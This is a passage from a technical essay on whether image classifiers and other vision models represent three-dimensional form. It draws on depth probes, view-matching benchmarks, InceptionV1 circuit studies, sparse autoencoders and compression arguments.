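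For the visible surface, they used two collections of pictures. NYUv2 contains indoor scenes recorded with a depth camera, and the depth probe trained on 24,231 of its images. NAVI contains photographs of 36 objects, each matched to an accurate digital model, and the researchers used 34 of them. The probe combined activations from three of a network's four stages through several convolutional layers. For each pixel it gave a probability p_b to each of 256 depths d_b, and its estimate was the average

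d = Σ_b p_b · d_b.

For rooms, the probe estimated depth in metres. For objects, the researchers rescaled depth to run from 0 at the nearest point to 1 at the farthest, because a small object nearby can produce the same image as a large one farther away. A similar probe estimated the surface normal, the direction a surface faces.

The table shows results for nine models. A depth estimate counts as correct if it differs from the true depth by a factor of less than 1.25, and a surface normal counts as correct if it is within 30 degrees of the true direction. DINOv2 was trained on unlabelled pictures, mainly to produce matching features for altered versions of the same picture. Stable Diffusion generates pictures from captions, SAM separates objects from their surroundings, and MiDaS estimates depth. ImageNet-22k, the larger collection used for the two models trained on class labels, includes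 ImageNet-1k's classes among many others.

| Model | Architecture | Training | Depth, rooms | Depth, objects | Normals, rooms | Normals, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Transformer | Unlabelled pictures | 93% | 69% | 85% | 82% |
| Stable Diffusion | Mostly convolutional | Generating pictures | 83% | 52% | 83% | 78% |
| DeiT III | Transformer | Class labels | 87% | 60% | 74% | 69% |
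| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | Class labels | 80% | 44% | 59% | 65% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | Convolutional | Filling in hidden regions | 83% | 49% | 78% | 71% |
| CLIP | Transformer | Captions | 52% | 25% | 63% | 56% |
| CLIP | Convolutional | Captions | 78% | 45% | 77% | 72% |
| SAM | Transformer | Outlining objects | 76% | 49% | 79% | 75% |
| MiDaS | Large transformer | Depth maps | 79% | 59% | 77% | 77% |

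El Banani and colleagues conclude that models trained on class labels do about as well as models trained on dense targets such as depth. DeiT III's results support this conclusion better for depth than for surface normals. It scored 87 per cent on indoor depth, compared with 79 per cent for MiDaS, a larger network trained on depth itself, but MiDaS scored higher on normals.

MiDaS scored low even though a network trained to estimate depth must compute it somewhere, so the score cannot depend only on whether the information is present. MiDaS may have been at a disadvantage because it had learned depth only up to an unknown scale, while the room task was in metres. On objects, where the scale did not matter, it scored about the same as DeiT III.

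The object test is also easier than it looks. The probe was trained on photographs of the 34 objects and tested on the same objects in other poses and surroundings, so it could have learned some of their forms during its own training. Testing it on new objects would have ruled this out.

### Results for convolutional classifiers

DeiT III is a transformer, so its results do not settle what a convolutional network learns from labels. The closest comparison is the ConvNeXt in the fourth row of the table, which scored 80 per cent for depth in rooms but only 44 per cent for depth on objects. Its score for normals in rooms was the lowest in the table. One explanation for these results is that the ConvNeXt encodes the general layout of a room with little detail. Surface normals can be calculated from the slope of a depth map, so an accurate and detailed depth map should yield accurate normals.

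A network could earn much of its depth score from general expectations about rooms. El Banani and colleagues found that the transformer version of CLIP captured little more than rough regularities, such as the floor being close to the camera, yet it was still correct for 52 per cent of room pixels. The ConvNeXt scored 28 points higher. CLIP is only a makeshift baseline, because the published tables include no untrained network, which might have scored higher or lower than CLIP.

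Convolution itself does not prevent a network from scoring well. The convolutional CLIP did far better than the transformer CLIP on all four measures, and it beat the ConvNeXt trained on labels by 18 points on surface normals in rooms. ConvNeXt-V2 did better still on depth. El Banani and colleagues list ConvNeXt-V2 as a model trained without labels, but the name of the file they used indicates later training on the labels of both ImageNet-22k and ImageNet-1k. If so, it is a second convolutional classifier, and its higher scores suggest that it retained information about surfaces from its first phase of training, without labels. The comparison is loose because the models also differed in other ways.

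The evidence for an ordinary classifier such as ResNet-50 is therefore indirect. Probes can estimate the depth of a room fairly well from the activations of a modern convolutional network trained on labels, but they estimate the form of an object poorly. This is some evidence that the network encodes depth, but much less than the headline results for transformers might suggest.

### Matching points across views

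Depth and normals describe only the surface visible in one picture. To test consistency between views, El Banani and colleagues took two photographs of the same object in different surroundings and compared the features at each position. This test needs no trained probe, so no probe can supply missing knowledge. For a point p in the first picture, they found the points q₀ and q₁ in the second with the most similar and next most similar features. They then scored how distinctive the match was by

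r = 1 − D(p, q₀)/D(p, q₁),

where D is the difference between two sets of features. If a headlamp's best match is at 0.1 and its next best at 0.5, r is 0.8. If two identical wheels are at 0.10 and 0.11, r is only 0.09. The researchers kept the 1000 matches with the highest r and counted how many were close to the correct point on the object's surface.

The next table shows the share of correct matches by the angle between the two views. Each model's results come from the layer with the highest average over the four angle ranges.

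| Model | Up to 30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 91% | 69% | 46% | 32% |
| DeiT III | 92% | 63% | 34% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 80% | 52% | 32% | 20% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 83% | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| MiDaS | 82% | 56% | 33% | 23% |
| Stable Diffusion | 91% | 59% | 26% | 11% |

Every model, including MiDaS, failed on most matches at the largest angles. The ConvNeXt trained on labels kept about a quarter of its accuracy, much like DeiT III. Stable Diffusion, which had done well on depth and normals, kept only an eighth of its accuracy.

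Part of the decline is unavoidable, because turning an object hides some of its surface. On a sphere seen from far away, a turn of θ degrees in depth leaves (180 − θ)/180 of the visible surface in view, or 42 per cent at 105 degrees. El Banani and colleagues did not exclude hidden points, although good features could avoid them by ranking visible points higher. But some networks also made poor matches for a model eagle that had turned within the plane of the picture, which hides none of its surface. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from unfamiliar tilts rather than depth, as in the labelling experiments.

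When Stable Diffusion matched parts of chairs across large changes of view, it tended to match a leg to the wrong leg and a corner of the seat to the wrong corner. The researchers suggest that its features combine the type of part with its position in the flat image, such as "chair leg, on the right". These features give the wrong match when the chair turns and a different leg is on the right. They could still match car wheels correctly in most photographs, because pictures that show two or more wheels are usually side views.

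Across all the models, scores on depth and surface normals had correlations above 0.82. They correlated less with scores on matching between views at large angles. A network can therefore encode the visible surface well without linking one view to another. El Banani and colleagues suggest that the models may hold separate representations for separate views, as in some theories of human vision, or that good features for flat images may be enough to estimate the visible surface.

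### Later tests of correspondence

One benchmark suggests greater consistency between views. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) tested seven frozen transformers on objects from 15 classes, such as stoves and guitar stands. They stored labelled patches from some views, then labelled each patch of a new view by a weighted vote of its 30 nearest neighbours. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true regions, from 0 to 1, averaged over the classes and the background.

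DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, scored 0.81 with stored views every 30 degrees, and 0.77 with one stored view and new views up to 90 degrees away. CLIP's score fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and that of TIPS, the least robust model, fell from 0.67 to 0.46. In all seven models, accuracy fell most steeply over the first small changes in angle.

These losses are much smaller than those for matching points, probably because the task is easier. To label a patch "stove", a network doesn't have to distinguish the stove's left side from its right. CLIP also succeeds at this task, even though its transformer version was the weakest model at matching points, which suggests that the test depends mostly on recognizing the type of object.

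In *SOCO*, Dünkel, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) separate these two abilities. They marked parts on 4000 ImageNet photographs from 100 classes and had models match parts between different objects of the same class. In the easier version, any part of the right type counts, so a front wheel may match a rear one. In the stricter version, the front left wheel must match the front left wheel. DINOv2 was right 78.9 per cent of the time in the easier version and 60.4 per cent in the stricter one. The gap consists of matches to the right kind of part in the wrong place on the object. When the two objects came from related classes, such as a car and a bus, the strict score fell to 54.9 per cent. DINOv3 scored 69.7, 55.5 and 49.4 per cent on the same three tests.

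The strict scores show that such models have some information about where a part belongs on an object. But a model could often succeed from the part's position in the flat image alone, as Stable Diffusion seemed to do with chair legs. Dünkel and colleagues also found that strict matching predicted success at estimating three-dimensional pose better than ImageNet accuracy did, so a network's accuracy at labeling images is a poor guide to how well it represents the arrangement of parts.

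Further training can make even the strongest models more consistent across views. Segre, Hirschorn and Avidan (2025), in *Multi-View Foundation Models*, attribute the inconsistency to training on isolated pictures. They added layers to DINOv2 that exchange information between several views of a scene, and trained the modified model on matching points. Matching improved, but when they classified ImageNet pictures by comparing features, accuracy fell from 62.5 to 58.0 per cent. The loss may come from training on indoor scenes, but the result gives no evidence that consistent features help a network classify pictures.

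### Information that the label may not depend on

Shape is the clearest case of information that is easy to read from a classifier's activations but has little influence on its answer. On cue-conflict images, linear probes identified the shape class far more often than ResNet-50 predicted it. Shape may still affect the network's class scores but be outweighed by texture.

*Shape or Texture* estimates how much of ResNet-50 encodes shape and how much encodes texture. To identify shape encoding, the researchers painted the same photograph in two different textures and measured how strongly each unit's activations correlated between the two versions. To identify texture encoding, they made the same measurement on two different objects painted in the same texture. From these correlations, they attributed 349 of the 2048 dimensions in the last stage to shape and 692 to texture. In a ResNet-50 trained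 on repainted photographs, they attributed 536 to shape and 477 to texture.

But not all of ResNet-50's 349 shape dimensions are evidence that it encodes outlines. BagNet-9 had 276 shape dimensions by the same method, although each of its units receives input from a region at most 9 pixels wide. Two paintings of the same photograph share small edges as well as outlines, so the method evidently counts very local shape too. The 73 additional dimensions in ResNet-50 are a better indication of how much shape it encodes on a larger scale.

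The researchers also trained a small convolutional probe to recover an object's silhouette from the frozen activations. In one example, a network trained on repainted photographs correctly labelled a bird, but the probe recovered only part of the bird's silhouette. The network could therefore assign the right shape class without encoding the complete outline in a form the probe could decode.

Training changes what a random network encodes. As ResNet-50 learned from ordinary photographs, the share of dimensions encoding shape in its last stage rose and the share encoding texture fell, although the trained network still classified images more by texture than by shape. Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen likewise found in 2020 that training strengthens some readable features and suppresses others. A network is more likely to use a property that becomes easier to read during training, but that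 property could also be a by-product of learning something else.

According to *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, the units in the top layers of deep networks that respond to orientation are not selective for complex objects. The network might make little use of orientation when naming objects, or other units might combine orientation with information about the object. Telling which is true requires changing the activations and seeing whether the network's answers change.

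### Changing what the probe reads

Thorat and colleagues made such changes in a small recurrent convolutional network, in which later layers send signals back to earlier ones. The network processed each picture in four steps and learned to recognise 20 classes of handwritten digits and clothing items among scattered fragments of other objects. It labelled 81.2 per cent of new pictures correctly. Linear probes could read the object's location, orientation and size, each with two possible values. The probes' average accuracy rose from 65.2 per cent at the first step to 84.9 per cent at the fourth, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

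The researchers then replaced the feedback signal for a picture with the signal from a version in which, for example, the object was in a different place. Any disturbance might lower accuracy, so in a control condition they changed the signal by the same amount in a random direction. They measured the importance of a property as

(accuracy with the control change − accuracy with the misleading change) / original accuracy.

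Misleading signals about location, orientation and size all did more harm than the control when they reached the convolutional layers. The network therefore used these properties to recognise objects, even though none of them determines the class. The probes could also read these properties from the signals that the last hidden layer sent to itself, but misleading changes there did no more harm than the control. Removing that connection altogether did not lower accuracy either, so the network carried the information there without needing it to recognise objects.

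The objects in this experiment were flat pictures rotated within the image, so it does not test three-dimensional structure. A similar experiment could test depth by rendering pairs of cars with the same outline and surface colours but different relief, such as a bulging bonnet and a flat one. It would find the difference between the two cars' activations that a depth probe reads, add it to the first car's activations and check whether the class scores change.

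With a linear probe, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. If the probe reads relief as v · h, adding αv/(v · v) to the activations h raises the reading by α. At ResNet-50's last layer, the lead of "car" over "teapot" then changes by

α (w_car − w_teapot) · v / (v · v),

where w_car and w_teapot are the weights for the two classes. If this is zero for every pair of classes, relief along v cannot affect the label at that layer, however accurately the probe reads it. It might still have influenced earlier layers, so the experimenter would have to repeat the test there.

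A change in the score would not by itself show that the network uses depth, because the direction v might also carry information about shading or the outline, either of which could alter the label on its own. The experimenter would need control changes of equal size, and separate probes to confirm that shading and outline had stayed the same. El Banani and colleagues read depth without altering any activations, so their results do not show whether depth affects a label.

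A further test of pose could change the viewing direction encoded in a network's activations from front to side, then measure how much round wheels and a pair of headlamps each raise the score for "car". If the network relates views to one another, the wheels should raise the score more than before and the headlamps less. If it encodes the direction but doesn't use it to recognize cars, both effects should stay the same.

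## Studies of individual units and circuits

A probe can recover a property from a network's activations without showing how the network computes it or which later units receive it. Researchers can learn more about both by tracing the weights that connect a single unit to earlier and later units. Most of this work concerns InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Under its other name, GoogLeNet, it showed a bias towards texture in the cue-conflict test. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in this network that respond to curves, cars and dog heads, and the groups of connected units, called circuits, that produce those responses. It was written partly to counter what its authors saw as a common belief that such networks detect only texture.

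### How researchers study a unit

One method, feature visualisation, creates an image that strongly excites a unit. The experimenter starts from random pixels x, calculates how the unit's activation a would change with each pixel, and repeatedly moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises it:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step. Every change serves to raise the activation, so the pattern that appears is one that excites the unit. Photographs that excite the unit are weaker evidence, as the example of the colour red and stop signs showed. But a synthetic image is an extreme case, and the unit may respond weakly to something quite different in ordinary photographs. Researchers therefore also look at photographs from the whole range of activations, not only the highest.

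A tuning curve shows how a unit's activation changes as one property of the stimulus varies, such as the angle of an arc. Tuning curves are easier to measure with drawn or rendered stimuli, because the experimenter can change the angle without changing anything else.

Researchers can trace a unit's response to earlier units by reading the weights that connect them. The weights between two units form a small grid, which shows where the earlier unit's pattern must appear to excite the later unit. They can test their reading by deleting a unit or building a copy of the circuit by hand.

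### Curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) used most of these methods on ten units in an early layer called mixed3b. Each unit responds to arcs in a particular range of orientations, typically with a radius of about 60 pixels. As an arc rotates, one unit's response fades and the next one's grows, so the ten together cover nearly all orientations.

The researchers examined one of the ten units in detail, which was active in about 11 per cent of cases across the dataset. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves of a very different orientation and unrelated images. When the unit responded strongly, the image almost always contained a curve close to its preferred orientation. But strong responses were rare, and the far more common weak ones were much less selective.

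To take account of both, the researchers multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurred. For example, an activation of 10 in 1 per cent of images would contribute as much to the unit's average output as an activation of 1 in 10 per cent. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, because they found faint curves in many of the other images when they visualised which earlier units had excited the detector. This check may be partly circular. The visualisation uses the detector's own weights, which are laid out along an arc, so its result could look curved even when the photograph does not.

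Drawn curves give clearer evidence. Some raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average, and changes in colour and brightness made little difference. However, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

Curve detectors get most of their input from line detectors and smaller curve detectors in the previous layer. The positive weights from a small detector with the same orientation lie along an arc, so short pieces of curve excite the unit if they line up into a longer one, while small detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Curve Circuits* by setting the weights of an artificial version of the circuit by hand. Its curve units responded much like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, although their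 responses were less robust to changes in colour and texture. The reconstruction involved hundreds of units over five layers, according to Olah's conference slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020).

The best-supported case in InceptionV1 is the curve detector, a unit that responds to local shape. The same curve detector can respond to part of a wheel rim or a clock face, largely regardless of the surface. InceptionV1 can contain such units and still have a low shape bias.

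The next layer, mixed4a, combines curves into what the researchers call 3D geometry. One of its units seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also had puzzling responses at two other angles. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so *Curve Detectors* suggests calling it a detector of tilted circles in space. But a circular rim seen from 30 degrees above its plane has the same outline as a flat ellipse half as high as it is wide. A better test would keep the ellipse fixed and vary the shading and the sides of the cup. If the unit represents tilt, it should respond less when those cues indicate that the ellipse is flat. Without such a test, the evidence shows only that the unit detects a contour typical of tilted rims. The researchers say that whether to describe a unit at this depth as detecting an abstract shape or a real-world object is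 a judgement call.

### The car detector

Further up the network, in mixed4c, Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to cars. Its inputs include units for windows and units for wheels, and the position of each matters. Windows excite it near the top of the region covered by its filter, and wheels near the bottom. In simplified form, its activation is

max(0, Σ_p [u(p) · window(p) + v(p) · wheel(p)] + b),

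where p is a position in the region, b is a constant, u is large only near the top and v only near the bottom. If we cut out the wheels and paste them above the windows, the sum falls, even though the picture still contains the same parts.

The unit therefore responds to how parts are arranged, which is a form of global shape. The circuit is a counterexample to the claim that convolutional networks detect only textures or unordered collections of parts, but it does not show how much the network's label depends on this arrangement.

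These weights show no sign of three-dimensional structure. Windows are above wheels in photographs of the front, side and rear of an upright car, so one flat template can cover many viewpoints. The template would fit an upside-down car badly, which is consistent with the errors other networks make on overturned vehicles.

### Dog heads facing left and right

ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so a network trained on it benefits from having units that detect dogs. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit across four layers that processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate, mirrored pathways. At each stage, units in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other. The pathways then join in units that respond to a head facing either way, which Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases".

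The table gives invented numbers for a simplified version of the circuit. Suppose the eyes, snout and fur give evidence l for a left-facing head and r for a right-facing one. After the two pathways inhibit each other, their activations are max(0, l − r) and max(0, r − l), and the final unit adds them.

| Picture | l | r | Left pathway | Right pathway | Final unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
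| Head facing right | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Jumbled parts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A unit that only added up eyes, fur and snouts would also respond to a jumble of these parts. In the real circuit, the two pathways are less strictly separated, because some features of heads reach the later units without passing through either one. The weights still depend on position. For example, a unit for a head with a neck responds only when the head is on the correct side.

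In his slides, Olah considers two simpler explanations for one of the dog-head units, that it detects only snouts or only a kind of fur found on heads. Feature visualisation produced an image with a snout, eyes and fur arranged like a head, which counts against both. However, *Zoom In* notes that the geometry of this image is impossible. A unit that checked whether the parts fitted together as a solid object should not respond so strongly to an impossible head, although feature visualisation may exaggerate the impossibility by mixing several views that each excite the unit.

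There is also some evidence that the network uses the direction. Olah reports that deleting the unit for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The slides give no error rates, so we cannot tell how large the effect was or whether deleting other units would have caused similar errors.

Each pathway in the circuit responds to the shape of a head, including the arrangement of its parts. The circuit connects two views where the pathways join, which is the closest thing in InceptionV1 to a concept that covers an object from several sides.

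### Why joining two views is not a model of form

The unit that joins the pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads only needs a positive weight from each. If the second pathway detected teapots instead, the unit would work in the same way and respond to dog heads and teapots. Its response to both orientations therefore does not show that the network represents them as views of one solid object.

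A similar unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation shows that it responds to a separate pattern for each, not to something they share. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. Their glossary classes both this unit and the dog-head detector as "multifaceted" features, which respond to several different cases. We describe the dog-head detector as tolerant of viewpoint and the cat-and-car unit as a mixture because we know which cases belong to the same object, but combining cases in one unit does not itself represent that difference.

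The mutual inhibition represents the fact that a head in a given place usually faces one way at a time, which is also true of heads in flat drawings. It does not enable the network to use the left side of a head to infer what the right side looks like.

The mirrored pathways support a more serious reply. If the weights for one direction mirror the weights for the other, the network has captured a relation between views, not just a list of them. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* studies this relation with rendered objects. Some neurons in the brain respond alike to left and right profiles of a face. The paper finds the same pattern in the later layers of convolutional networks trained to recognise objects, even when the training pictures include no faces. It also finds the pattern for other kinds of object with matching left and right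 halves.

The explanation involves no depth. Training on symmetrical objects produces pairs of features that are mirror images of each other. Let f be the map of one such feature and f′ the map of its partner, and let M be the operation that flips a picture x from left to right. Then

f(Mx)(p) = f′(x)(Mp),

meaning that the first feature responds to the flipped picture wherever its partner would respond to the original, with the position flipped as well. If a later unit adds up both maps over all positions, the order of the positions no longer matters, and the unit gives the same response to x and Mx. For an animal with matching sides, the right profile looks roughly like the left profile flipped, so the unit tolerates a half-turn of the animal. A flip of the flat picture is enough to explain this.

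The dog-head circuit thus concerns an unusually easy pair of views. A head seen from the front is not a flipped version of its profile, since turning the head hides one cheek and changes how far the snout sticks out in the image. To show a model of form in space, researchers would need to find a circuit that relates views of this harder kind. Write f(θ) for a layer's activations when an object has turned by an angle θ. The circuit would contain some operation T with

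f(θ + Δ) ≈ T(Δ) f(θ),

at least for surfaces visible in both views. The same T should work for many objects, and applying T(30°) twice should give about the same result as applying T(60°) once. A classifier has no obvious need to predict other views, so it might instead use such an operation to turn every view back to a standard one.

The decisive experiment would teach the network a new object from one side only, then delete the circuit. If the network could still recognize the object from that side but no longer from new angles, the circuit would be doing what a three-dimensional model is supposed to do. Separate detectors joined at the end would not produce this result.

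### Splitting units with sparse autoencoders

Polysemantic units make such circuits hard to find. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight may stand for 25 different relations. In the layer after the car detector, InceptionV1 creates polysemantic units by spreading the car signal over several units, many of which mainly detect dogs, instead of devoting one to cars. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. Later layers can still separate the two signals as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, and the sharing frees units for other purposes.

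A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activations x at one position as

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i,

where b is a constant, each d_i is a fixed pattern of activation across the units, called a feature, and f_i(x) is the strength of that feature. There are more features than units, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once. The hope is that each feature will then have a single meaning.

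In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers, using 5 billion sampled activations. The autoencoder for the layer mixed3b had eight times as many features as the layer has units. The known curve detectors left gaps at some orientations, and Gorton found features that filled several of them. Another unit responded to two very different curves, and the autoencoder represented it mainly with two single-curve features and one that still combined both curves. As Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the combined feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger, so how a unit splits depends partly on the penalty the experimenter chooses.

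In one of the examples, a unit in mixed3b responds to boundaries, preferably with fur on one side. Gorton's autoencoder split it into a feature for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur. The unit appears to contribute to detecting both shape and texture, but a researcher who looked only at the unit would have to label it as a detector of one or the other.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied the layers that contain the dog-head circuit, replacing the penalty with a rule that only the 32 strongest features may be active at once. In mixed4b he found features for animals facing left and animals facing right. Both feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which in turn contributes to features for white fluffy fur and for dogs' legs. The pattern of combining left-facing and right-facing features therefore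 also appears in an analysis that does not treat individual units as the basic parts.

The evidence for these connections is fairly coarse. To trace a connection, Bozoukov removed all the activations at the position that best matched a feature, found which position in the next layer changed most, and looked for the feature most similar to the activations there. This removes everything the network encodes at that position, not just the animal's direction. The meaning of the features is also uncertain. He describes the joined feature in one place as representing animal faces and in another as representing animals near the bottom of the picture. If the second description is better, the feature is less general than the first suggests.

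*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) looks for relations between features more directly. It trains a variant of the autoencoder on the activations produced by rotated and reflected pictures, so each feature has a version for each transformation. In mixed3b, a curve feature matched itself only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched itself after half a turn, as expected. The method captures how one view relates to another, but only for rotations in the image plane. An equivalent study of rotation in depth would need rendered objects.

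Researchers have also begun to apply sparse autoencoders to newer networks. Sharma (2026) trained one on the last stage of a ConvNeXt that classifies aircraft, in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. Aircraft are rigid and have digital models, so they would be suitable for testing whether a feature stays active as the object turns.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should use controlled experiments to check whether a feature means what it seems to mean, such as "facing left". Their method lets them change a feature as well as look at example photographs. In the dog-head circuit, an experimenter could weaken "facing left", strengthen "facing right" and see whether later units respond as they do to a real right-facing head. If they did, this would show that the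 network uses the direction features as described, but it would not show that the network derives one view from the other.

### Selected examples and unexplained units

Researchers look for units they can interpret and present the clearest, so the published circuits are not a random sample. The cases above establish that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. Gorton says that her paper offers examples, not a systematic defence of the trend she believes they represent, and Bozoukov does not offer a complete list of features either.

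It is also unclear whether these findings apply to networks other than InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet-50, but they call their evidence that different networks learn similar features anecdotal, and that evidence concerns simple features from early layers. ResNet-50 may have a similar car detector or dog-head circuit, or it may classify images differently.

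In slides from 2020, Olah estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80 per cent of the units in the early layers. The share in the later layers must therefore have been below 30 per cent. Units in the later layers combine large parts of an object and keep responding when the viewpoint changes, so a circuit for three-dimensional form could have gone unnoticed there. The autoencoder studies have since described more features in these layers, but only as selected examples. Not having found such a circuit is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

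## Comparisons with models trained on pixels or on several views

Training on labels may do little to make a network learn the form of solid objects. Other training goals may do more, such as predicting every pixel of a photograph or working out the camera's positions from several photographs. Some networks trained in these ways encode far more geometry than researchers have found in ordinary classifiers. But they also differ from classifiers in size, architecture and training data, so the training goal may not fully explain the difference.

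### Predicting the picture instead of the label

Photographs contain far more bits than their labels, and a network the size of ResNet-50 is large enough to memorise the labels of ImageNet-1k but not the photographs. To predict new photographs well, it would have to rely on regularities in the photographs.

Three-dimensional form is one regularity that could help. On a matte surface, the brightness of a pixel is roughly

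I = ρ · max(0, n · l),

where ρ is the share of light the paint reflects, n is the surface normal, and l gives the direction and strength of the light. A short description of a bonnet's curve, its paint and the position of the sun could therefore predict the brightness of thousands of pixels.

With two pictures of the same scene, form helps even more. Suppose two cameras stand side by side at a distance B and face the same way. Between the two pictures, a point at depth Z shifts sideways by

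d = fB/Z

pixels, where f is the focal length measured in pixels. With f = 1000 and B = 0.1 metres, a car 5 metres away shifts by 20 pixels and a wall 20 metres away by 5. Anyone who has the first picture and knows these depths can predict most of the second.

The saving is less certain for a single photograph. The pixels of a smooth bonnet are also easy to predict from their neighbours, so knowledge of form can save only the bits that this simpler rule leaves over. Some of those bits are noise, which no knowledge of cars would help the network predict. If the last bit of every colour value were random, for example, that noise would take 150,000 bits per photograph to encode.

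### A camera beside a motorway

Burfoot (2010), in *Compression Rate Method for Empirical Science and Application to Computer Vision*, proposed studying vision through lossless image compression. A researcher would turn a theory of how things look into a compression program and run it on a large image database. Theories would be compared by description length, with shorter being better. Any program that compressed the images would have captured some structure in them.

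Burfoot's main example is a fixed camera beside a motorway. The background hardly changes, so most of the bits describe passing cars. A first program could treat each car as a rigid body and predict the next frame by shifting its pixels. A better one would also model wheels as dark tyres around pale hubcaps, and paintwork as a single colour. A more advanced program would store the dimensions of each make and model once, then encode each passing car by its category.

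A large database can justify a large model. In one of Burfoot's examples, a model that takes 100 Mb is worth having if it saves 500 Mb on a database of 10 Gb. He quotes Hinton and colleagues, who made a similar point about neural networks. A training example constrains a classifier's parameters by only as many bits as it takes to specify the label, but it constrains a model of images by as many bits as it takes to specify the whole image.

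The proposal assumes that the best compression will require abstractions such as a car's position, outline and model. Burfoot, who calls this the reusability hypothesis in his draft book, *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011), admits that it may be wrong. When he presented the idea on an online forum, one reader doubted that a human-level explanation of a picture could improve lossless compression. Another pointed out that an approximate theory still saves bits if the sender has few exceptions to correct.

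Burfoot expected the method to work on the motorway video before arbitrary pictures. He thought images from Flickr, such as most of ImageNet's, varied too much for early progress. Even the motorway video might not require three-dimensional models. Every car passes the fixed camera in much the same way, so a program could store a series of flat views for each model of car. With a moving camera, it would have to store more views.

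### Compression without knowledge of objects

Later results suggest that a program can compress images well without such abstractions. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on text. They gave it small greyscale patches of ImageNet photographs as sequences of numbers and used its predicted probabilities for each next value to encode the patches. This compressed them to 43.4 per cent of their original size, compared with 58.5 per cent for PNG, a format designed for images.

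PNG exploits the similarity of neighbouring pixels, and Chinchilla presumably used more elaborate patterns of the same general kind. A model trained mainly on text had little opportunity to learn how a car looks from several sides, and a small patch seldom shows a whole car. The 43.4 per cent figure also excludes the model itself, which takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, while the patches take about one gigabyte. Burfoot's rule counts the size of the program, so by that rule Chinchilla did not compress the patches.

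Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lossless data compression by large models*, used a model trained on images instead and reported significantly better compression of pictures and video. An earlier version of the paper, titled *Understanding is Compression* (2024), aimed to show that better understanding implies better compression. The argument about three-dimensional form needs the converse, that better compression implies better understanding, and Chinchilla's result is a reason to doubt that. A short file would be evidence that a model has learned three-dimensional form only if no simpler regularity could make the file as short.

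### Depth in image generators and errors in their pictures

Image generators provide a more direct test, because researchers can look for geometry in both their activations and the pictures they produce. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion learns to remove noise from pictures, and generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Its training target is the whole picture rather than a single label.

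In *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg trained linear probes on Stable Diffusion's activations. The probes recovered depth and separated the main object from its background at early denoising steps, when a person could hardly make out anything in the noise. When the researchers edited these internal representations, the generated picture changed accordingly. This is evidence that the model uses the information it encodes, which El Banani and colleagues' probes could not show.

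The finished pictures still contain geometric errors. In a real photograph, lines that are parallel in the world converge on a single vanishing point, and shadows match the light source. Ayush Sarkar and colleagues tested whether generated pictures follow such rules in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2024). They selected pictures that simple detectors had mistaken for real photographs, then trained one classifier on measurements of perspective, one on measurements of straight lines, and one on measurements of objects and their shadows. All three reliably distinguished generated pictures from real ones without receiving any pixels.

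These findings are compatible. A rough depth map is enough to put a car in front of a wall, but it does not determine exactly where the car's shadow should fall. A classifier can also detect a statistical difference between two collections of pictures even if many of the generated ones contain no error that a person would notice.

More recent generators have similar trouble keeping a scene consistent from several sides. In *Can These Views Be One Scene?*, Paul, Kaushik and Yuille (2026) gave eight systems a few photographs of a scene and had each generate a video circling it. They then ran COLMAP on the videos. COLMAP is a reconstruction program that matches distinctive points between frames and rejects matches that no arrangement of cameras could explain. To measure how much of the circle COLMAP recovered, they subtracted the widest gap between the cameras it placed from 360 degrees.

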